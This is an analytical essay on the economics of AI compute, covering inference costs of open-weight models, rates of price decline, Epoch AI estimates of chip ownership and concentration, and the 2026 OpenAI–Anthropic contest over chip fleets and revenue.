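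DeepSeek has published real figures, though for older and smaller models. Over 24 hours in February 2025, it served V3 and R1, which have 671 billion weights each, on an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from saved caches, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. Assigning the whole cost to output tokens gives about 52 cents per million, compared with R1's list price of $2.19. DeepSeek calculated that its revenue would have been about $562,000 if it had billed every token at R1's prices. Its actual revenue was much lower because the app was free and V3 was cheaper.

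### What hosts charge

Independent hosts such as Together and Fireworks download the weights, buy or rent chips and sell access by the token. OpenRouter passes requests to many of them, so a customer can easily switch to a cheaper host. This competition should push prices down towards the cost of the chips.

In early 2025, Together charged about $7 per million tokens for DeepSeek's R1 and Fireworks about $8, more than three times DeepSeek's own price. The two hosts probably had fewer users sharing each set of chips and less refined software than DeepSeek, and some customers would pay extra to keep their data out of China.

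*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to run models on standard tests, assumed that hosts of open-weight models can't charge much more than their chips cost, since anyone can run the same file. The study did not measure hosts' costs, but its data allow an indirect check. If competition was reducing profits on closed models, prices across the whole market should have fallen faster than prices for open-weight models alone. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, prices fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. On GPQA Diamond the rates were close, at 5.3 and 4.6. The faster fall across the whole market fits the idea that hosts of open-weight models had less profit to lose, but the margins of error are wide enough that there may be no real difference.

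Prices for the same model can also differ by seller. In *The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute found a model that was released with a discounted price from its developer, a standard price listed by an aggregator, and different prices from resellers. A low price may not last either. Gundlach and colleagues found that some older models became more expensive, generally because cheap hosts had stopped offering them. A user who depends on an open-weight model may then have to pay more or find chips to run it.

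Customers are moving to open-weight models, mainly for routine work. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An unnamed investor expected open models eventually to handle 95% of businesses' requests. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) also describes companies looking beyond American suppliers.

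*China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, goes further and argues that China has already won this part of the market, since Chinese models handle most of the more than 20 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each week. But OpenRouter's traffic is a small sample, because the official count of China's own use is more than a hundred times as large.

Publishing the weights helps a developer that is short of chips. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a personal essay, argues that open release turns China's chip shortage into wider distribution. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for an American congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

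Distributing an open model widely doesn't give its developer more chips. When an American company runs Kimi K3 on an American cloud, the cloud earns the computing revenue and Moonshot may earn nothing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many developers of open models "compute-poor" and estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Free models can therefore increase demand for other companies' computing capacity while the models' developers struggle to pay for the next training run.

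### Ord's two predictions

Toby Ord argued that the growth of inference would make open-weight models matter less. When a developer puts most of its computing into training, it has already paid for the model's ability, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that ability for free. If good answers depend instead on a great deal of inference, the user has to pay for that computing with every task. Ord thought stolen weights would lose value for the same reason.

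Reasoning models have shifted costs toward inference. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) broke down the cost of running reasoning models on a range of tests and found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of it. Raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on GPQA Diamond increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. Higher effort generally improved accuracy only slightly.

The same study found that long reasoning is wasteful for looking up facts, formatting text and giving short answers. Users can turn it down for such work, so a free model keeps most of its value there. Ord's prediction applies best to long, difficult tasks, and even those may be affordable. Redwood Research estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. A small company could pay for a few such tasks but might not find enough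 chips for a million.

Ord also predicted that heavy inference might leave more room for small companies. Like other software, a language model has had a large upfront cost and a small cost for each extra customer. This favours the company with the most customers, which can spread the upfront cost more widely and so tends to drive out the others. Size is less of an advantage if most of the cost comes from producing each answer.

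Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each spend $1 billion on training and that an answer costs 0.1 cents to run. One company sells 1 trillion answers, so training adds 0.1 cents to each, for a total of 0.2 cents. The other sells 100 billion, so each of its answers costs 1.1 cents, more than five times as much. If each answer needs 100 times as much inference, the totals are 10.1 cents and 11 cents, a difference of only 9%. A host that uses a free model has no training cost and pays 10 cents per answer.

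The two predictions are compatible because one is about the cost per answer and the other is about the number of answers. Heavy inference lets the smaller company charge almost the same price as the larger one, but it also cuts the number of answers each chip can produce by 99%. Each company's sales are then limited by its supply of chips. The industry could have many profitable small companies while a few large fleets of chips produce most of the answers.

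Ord also leaves out economies of scale in inference. In the example of the 3-trillion-weight model, each token cost a sixth as much on eight servers as on three. Larger buyers may also pay less for chips and keep them busier by serving customers in different time zones. The number of small hosts on OpenRouter suggests that they can survive these disadvantages, but organisations that run a large model only for themselves usually can't avoid them.

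### Wider access and a continuing lead

Researchers had described a similar split before reasoning models existed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who benefits when training becomes cheaper. One of them is the same Lennart Heim who later wrote about American and Chinese chips. Their model has a single equation:

p = f(i)

Here i is what a developer spends on training compute, p is the resulting model's performance, and f rises over time as chips and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

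As f rises, reaching a given performance takes less money each year, so more people can do it (the access effect). A given sum also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagined three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. The large investor reaches a new ability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has moved on to something better.

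The lead can disappear if performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending on that task is almost worthless and everyone eventually catches up. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledged that leaders might keep their position through existing customers or economies of scale.

Open weights let an individual use a model without waiting until they can afford to train one. Pilz and colleagues noted this, but their equation covers only the cost of training a model, not the cost of running it. They briefly considered running costs when they discussed defence against misuse. In an early form of the argument about fleets, they wrote that even near a performance ceiling, large investors might protect others through a "superior quantity of inference compute", by running more copies or faster ones.

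The equation can be adapted to inference if i is spending on running a model and p is the amount of work done. As inference gets cheaper, a small fleet can do work that only a large one could do a few years earlier, while the large fleet can do even more. The speed of this change depends on how fast the cost of a given task falls.

### How fast a fixed task gets cheaper

Most studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It reports yearly declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score.

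Prices per token can mislead because a newer model may use many more tokens for the same job. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on a whole test. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate for software tasks rests on only 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough that costs may have risen. Costs fell faster for better models. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

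Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. They also found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly had the top scores.

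Later estimates of the pace differ. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that costs were falling 13-fold a year, measured per task rather than per token. A LessWrong post on inference costs for hard coding tasks found that the cost of reaching a given accuracy on one programming test often fell more than 100-fold in two years, or at least tenfold a year.

Zhu's index shows a much slower decline, of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It tracks prices per token across the whole market, holding model quality constant. The index fell only in 2025 and was flat for the first seven months of 2026. It isn't directly comparable with the others, since it uses list prices and averages over models that few careful buyers would choose. The rate also depends on the benchmarks Zhu used to measure quality. Removing six suspect ones barely changed the model ranking but lowered the annual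 decline to about 29%.

Zhu's first version, in August 2026, also included a result for the price of a completed task. The November revision withdraws it because Zhu had taken a single measurement of each model's token use from that summer and applied it to every earlier month. The corrected data cannot show whether the price per task rose or fell.

A yearly rate can be turned into the time a tenfold fall would take, which is how long a rival with a tenth of the chips would need to do today's larger workload if each chip's output grew as fast as prices fell:

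| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cost of a task | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models, without cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 24 months |
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | 54 months |

The rates of 5-fold and 10-fold suggest that the rival would catch up with today's workload in 12 to 17 months. But prices fall partly because new chips get cheaper and profits shrink, and neither makes an existing chip do more. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better models and software by looking only at open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They found that prices still fell 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, so a rival that keeps the same chips would need about two years.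 The margin of error is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which gives a range of 14 months to more than five years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the inference a task needs tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. Users of an open-weight model get this saving for free, but they depend on a developer who can afford the training.

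### When having enough is enough

The larger fleet benefits from the same savings. After a tenfold improvement, a rival with a tenth of the chips can do as much as the larger company did before, but still only a tenth of what it does now. That ratio holds only if both learn the new methods at the same time and their fleets grow equally fast. Published weights and software help rivals learn the methods on time, but fleets may grow at different rates, and a rival that adds no chips falls behind quickly. Epoch AI estimates in a November 2026 data insight that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, counting memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

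Whether the ratio matters depends on the work. Suppose two insurers each need a model to read 500,000 documents a day. One has capacity for 1 million, and the other has capacity for only 100,000, a fifth of what it needs. After a tenfold improvement both can read everything, and the first insurer's extra capacity gives it no advantage in this work. Much of the routine business that Krikorian described is like this, since the number of customer enquiries or invoices doesn't grow when the model gets cheaper.

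Economists often describe a contest with a formula in which a competitor's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort of both sides. With ten times the chips, the larger side's chance is 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%. Doubling both sides' efficiency makes it 20 ÷ (20 + 2), which is the same. If effort has diminishing returns and counts only as its square root, the chance falls to 76%, but it still doesn't change when both sides' efficiency doubles.

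Pilz and colleagues gave trading, lawsuits and competition for attention as examples of contests in which a small lead in performance can bring a large reward. Running more copies of a model than rivals do might have the same effect in trading, where a company that examines more signals may find a mispriced share first. It probably matters less in a lawsuit, since a judge will read only so many pages. Cybersecurity lies between the two. Defenders and attackers compete to find the same flaws, but a program has a limited number of them, and a small defender that has fixed nearly all of them gains little from running more copies.

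Many businesses do both kinds of work. A drug company needs only enough computing to process its trial records, but it competes with other companies to patent a promising molecule first. An open-weight model and a few rented servers would probably be enough for the records, and will soon be more than enough as inference gets cheaper. In the search for molecules, the same model gives the company an equal start, but a competitor that can test ten times as many candidates still has an advantage.

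The amount of compute a company needs can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a test stayed flat or rose, even though reaching a given score became far cheaper, because people chose larger models that reasoned for longer. An insurer that now wants summaries of its documents may later want agents to investigate each claim, and a fleet of chips that was large enough for the summaries would then be too small.

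## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

A company that needs more chips can buy or rent them, but it competes for them with everyone else who wants to run AI. The third step of the argument is that a few actors already control far more chips than their rivals. Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so the best public test of this claim is a set of estimates from Epoch AI.

### How to count another company's chips

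For its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips sold each quarter from chipmakers' revenue, reported prices and company statements. It then converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia discloses the most, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

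Nvidia says its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. To estimate how many chips each one owns, Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' reports, then checks the result against each company's capital spending (*Methodology*). It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google.

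Estimating who uses the chips takes more guesswork than estimating who owns them. The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has published the electrical power of the data centres it rents. The calculation in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this probably covers the computing equipment alone, and its allowances for rounding and error bring the central figure to 1,950 megawatts.
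2. A server with H100s needs about 1,450 watts per chip. A server with Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090, but a GB200 does the arithmetic of 2.5 H100s. A megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e of the older chip or 1,210 of the newer one.
3. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. That mix averages about 890 H100e per megawatt, and 1,950 × 890 is about 1.74 million.

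A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million. But if the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and the rest of the buildings, the fleet would be only a little over 1 million.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a surge of spending late in the year could explain the difference. An estimate based on the cloud bills would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e, compared with 1.19 million based on the memo.

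Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, used about 1.58 million H100e. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, about 69% of them were running, and DeepMind used perhaps 46% of those. The 46% figure is largely a guess, since Google says only that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs depends on a similar guess, which Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest to measure because most of its chips are in two data centres in Memphis.

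Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for December 2025:

| Developer | Chips in use, central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the larger fleet. The documentation lists 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI rather than 615,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

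Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five therefore used about 38% of the running chips in the first case and 51% in the second.

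### Owners and users

The list of owners is quite different from the list of users. Google owned 5 million H100e, about a quarter of all the chips sold, and almost 4 million of its H100e were TPUs. DeepMind used about a third of Google's chips. The rest ran Google's advertising and search, served cloud customers or had not yet been installed. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used, but it probably used about half of its running chips to choose posts and advertisements.

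OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its bill for computing and infrastructure in the same months was $8.95 billion. Ownership may become more common, since Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes plans for its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

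The work a developer can do today depends on the chips it uses, whether it owns or rents them. Ownership matters when a rental contract ends, because the owner can then decide who gets the chips next, and some owners sell models that compete with their customers' models.

Some chips are hard to assign to any one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, but including them could raise it by up to a quarter, to about 2.2 million H100e. Epoch AI does count the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their customers toward Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

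About 10 million of the H100-equivalents (H100e) in operation were used for other purposes. Epoch AI has no breakdown of these, but it lists smaller developers and hosts of open-weight models as likely users, and image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems as likely uses.

### Four ways to measure concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Under the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version.

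If the five developers are the whole market, their shares are 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. The squares of these shares add up to about 2,200, so the market is highly concentrated by the 2023 standard. If the market is all 16 million running chips, the same fleets have shares of 10.9%, 9.9%, 7.4%, 6.2% and 3.8%, and the squares add up to only about 325. The unidentified users would add more, but not much unless some of them are very large.

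Much of the first result comes from counting five companies, because the index for five companies cannot fall below 2,000. Errors in the estimates matter far less. If DeepMind's fleet were at the top of its range, this index would rise only to about 2,450.

The same index can measure concentration among the owners and makers of AI chips. Among owners, Google's 25% share and Meta's 11.5% contribute about 760 points. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold roughly another 34.5%, which adds at least about 400 points however it is divided. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, which contributes at least 3,600 points to the index for makers.

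| Market | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|
| Fleets of the five developers only | about 2,200 |
| All running chips, by user | about 325 from the five developers |
| All chips sold, by owner | at least 1,150 from the five hyperscalers |
| All chips sold, by maker | at least 3,600 from Nvidia |

Competition authorities define a market by asking what customers could switch to if a seller raised its price. An insurer that wants a model to read routine documents could switch to any host with an open-weight model and spare chips, so the wide market is right for that work. A company that needs the best available model for a long, difficult task can choose among only a few developers, so the narrow market fits better.

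Chips can also move between uses. The chips that select Instagram videos could run agents if agents earned more, which is a reason to define the market widely. But advertising systems earn Meta and Google a lot of money, and contracts for rented chips often last about five years. Frontier developers could therefore gain access to the 10 million other chips, but it would take time and money.

A compute advantage also depends on the gap between particular rivals, which the index doesn't measure. OpenAI's fleet was about 2.8 times the size of SpaceXAI's, the widest gap among the five. If value grows as the square root of the work done, a 2.8-fold lead in chips yields only about 1.7 times the value. The tenfold gaps that the argument relies on are between these five and everyone else.

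### Ten good models, five large fleets

In 2026, at least six developers had a model within about six months of the best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met this standard on Epoch AI's index in June. Moonshot and Amazon met it by Raschka's measure in December, though Amazon barely did. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and SpaceXAI would bring the total to ten, but their position is less certain.

By Epoch AI's central estimates, three developers had at least a million H100e at the end of 2025, and Meta Superintelligence Labs fell just short. SpaceXAI had passed a million by mid-2026. Its parent had about 1.4 million in its two Memphis data centres, and about 1.1 million left after renting some to Anthropic. So about five of the ten developers had roughly a million H100e or more. Amazon might be a sixth, but Epoch AI does not know how many chips Amazon devotes to its own models.

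All of these large fleets belong to American companies. No count of individual Chinese developers' chips is available, but ChinaTalk estimated that all Chinese companies together had 2.8 million H100e, so at most two of them could have had a million each.

Owning many AI chips doesn't guarantee a leading model either. According to Second Thoughts' May 2026 newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them were having little success. Its main example is Meta, although Meta's Muse Spark was not far behind the leaders.

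### How long a large share lasts

The five developers' combined fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, from about 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's central estimates, while the world's stock tripled. Their share of all the chips ever sold rose from about 22% to 31%. Concentration among the five barely changed, with an index of about 2,200 in both years, although OpenAI probably overtook DeepMind.

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out where such growth leads. Suppose that two leaders together hold 20% of the world's running chips, which is close to its estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic. If their fleets quadruple every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year:

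share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The leaders' share doubles to about 40% in two and a half years, passes 80% in five, and would reach 100% in under six. Before then, either the leaders must slow down or the world must build chips faster.

The forecast is very sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year and, with better chips, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold. At that rate the leaders' share would take about seven years to double. If a holder of 20% stops buying, growth elsewhere cuts its share to under 7% within a year, even though its chips keep running.

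| Years | Leaders' fleets grow 4-fold | Leaders' fleets grow 3.3-fold | Holder buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 0.1% |

In all three columns, the world's stock of chips triples each year. A company with 1 million chips would have to add 2 million in the first year and 6 million in the second just to keep a 20% share. Its compute advantage therefore lasts only as long as it can keep paying for new chips.

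Rapid growth also helps newcomers, because when the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips are new. xAI, founded in 2023, had about 200,000 H100e by the end of 2024 and three times as many a year later. Positions within the leading group can also change fast. Forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would erase most or all of OpenAI's lead in power capacity.

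According to newer data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in H100 equivalents from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Epoch AI's index of capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period, mainly because of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An owner with 20% of that capacity who bought no chips during the year would have ended it with 4.3%.

A fleet's age therefore matters as much as its size. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's stock measured by arithmetic performance, but about 73% of its capacity to run agents, according to a Russian report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was mostly Blackwell, while perhaps half of Anthropic's was Amazon's Trainium2, which is about as power-efficient as the generation before Blackwell. OpenAI's lead in running agents may therefore have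 been larger than the table of fleets suggests. However, the index measures theoretical performance. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell systems reached only about half the predicted speed.

### Money, power and a few factories

A company can keep quadrupling its chip fleet only if it can fund the purchases. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle already invest more than their operations bring in, and the hyperscalers have turned to borrowing and selling shares. Developers also depend on investors, and OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion, less than the $30 billion the company had hoped for.

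Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their fleets only if total investment more than doubled every year. Even exact doubling would raise investment from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of the present American economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth in investment is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' growth will slow to the pace of the whole industry, and their share will stop rising.

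Electricity may become scarce sooner than money. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 large AI computing sites and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. If the trend continued, the largest site in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and they expected power to be the main constraint. They were concerned with training. Power limits inference less, since copies of a finished model can run wherever there is spare power, but there must still be enough power in total.

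AI chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Even Google, which designs its own chips, called TPUs, has reportedly had to buy large quantities of Nvidia's because it could not get enough TPUs. Supply can still grow quickly. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

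A rival that tries to catch up also has to wait for capacity. Anthropic linked its 2026 results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Renting chips at short notice was becoming more expensive, with hourly prices rising about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

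A compute advantage built during a boom would last longest if a general shortage followed. If a lack of power, memory or factory space slowed growth in the world's stock of chips to 1.3-fold a year, the holder of 20% that bought nothing would still have about 15% after one year and 9%, rather than less than 1%, after three. Leaders could no longer raise their share quickly, but followers would have even more trouble getting the chips they lacked.

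## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: did the larger fleet win customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to a direct test of whether a larger fleet of chips wins customers when models are similar. Their best models were level on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, they sell to many of the same companies, and OpenAI began the year with a fleet a third to a half larger than Anthropic's. If a larger fleet does win customers, OpenAI's sales should have pulled ahead.

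### OpenAI's note to investors

On 8 April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a note with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, a newsletter article that quotes much of the note, OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. If it has about 12 in 2027, its capacity will be 1.5 to 1.7 times Anthropic's by these estimates, up from 1.4 times in 2025.

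OpenAI told investors that the gap mattered "because compute is now a product constraint", meaning that a company without enough chips can't improve its products or serve everyone who wants them. It also said the advantage renews itself, because newer chips train better models and produce cheaper tokens, and the savings pay for products that bring in more customers.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent its note to investors after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors of its advantage over a competitor when both companies were considering a stock market listing and critics had said OpenAI was spending too much on data centres. It also pointed investors to a Stratechery analysis suggesting that Anthropic might have limited Mythos to a few partners because it lacked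 the chips to serve everyone. Anthropic said the reason was safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

At least one of OpenAI's estimates has held up. In November, *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, cited two people who said Anthropic expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Both figures fit the ranges in the note.

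Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had taken the opposite view of how much capacity to buy. At a conference in December 2025 he said that some players were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, and most listeners took him to mean OpenAI. In February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals, who seemed to him not to have worked out the risks. AI companies have to order capacity long before they know how much customers will want, so they risk either paying for idle chips or having to turn customers away. Amodei described a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that a mistake was hard to avoid.

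Quartz reports that OpenAI replied in its note that Anthropic's caution looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". The criticism had some merit, since Anthropic was already running out of computing power in late 2025, according to The Indian Express, and had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices.

### The shortage of early 2026

*AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that during the shortage an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% late in 2025 and begun asking smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one.

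Claude's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That amounts to almost 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime common in cloud computing. The Journal attributed the outages to a lack of capacity, though faulty software can also cause them. In late March Anthropic began to limit the tokens that users could use on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. One customer complained of reaching his limit in 45 minutes after weeks of never reaching it.

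Some customers left Anthropic. David Hsu, chief executive of Retool, which makes tools for building business software, thought Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model for companies like his, but he moved Retool's AI agent to an OpenAI model because Anthropic had "just been going down all the time". This is the clearest case of a larger fleet winning a customer who preferred the other company's model.

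OpenAI could take on Retool as a customer, but it had no spare chips either. Token use through its API rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI decided to close Sora, its app for generating video, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said OpenAI was giving up some projects because it didn't have enough compute. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI also started charging business users of Codex, its coding agent, by the token instead of by the message. GitHub and Windsurf, which sell coding assistants, set new limits in the same weeks.

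### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

Anthropic grew fastest in the months when its service was failing. Its annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and $30 billion in early April. It was $47 billion when the company closed a funding round on 28 May, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is more than a fivefold rise in five months, or nearly 40% a month.

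OpenAI had been far ahead a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of the same quarter in 2025, which implies about $3.4 billion then. Anthropic earned less than that, about $2.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2025 together. This follows from the growth rate in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), an article on Anthropic's prospectus. By the spring of 2026 the order had reversed:

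| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, July to September 2026 | loss of $10.9 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) |

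Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic's by 47%. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its third-quarter revenue and growth rate.

Anthropic's column is more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from a filing with the US securities regulator, while OpenAI's comes from unnamed people who knew what the company had told its investors. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the share of each sale kept by resellers, such as cloud companies, and books that share as a sales cost, according to Tom's Hardware.

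This difference probably can't explain the whole gap. If OpenAI counts only the money it receives, resellers would have to keep about 41% of everything Anthropic's customers paid in the third quarter for the two companies' revenue to be equal. A cut that large is implausible, particularly because many customers buy from Anthropic directly.

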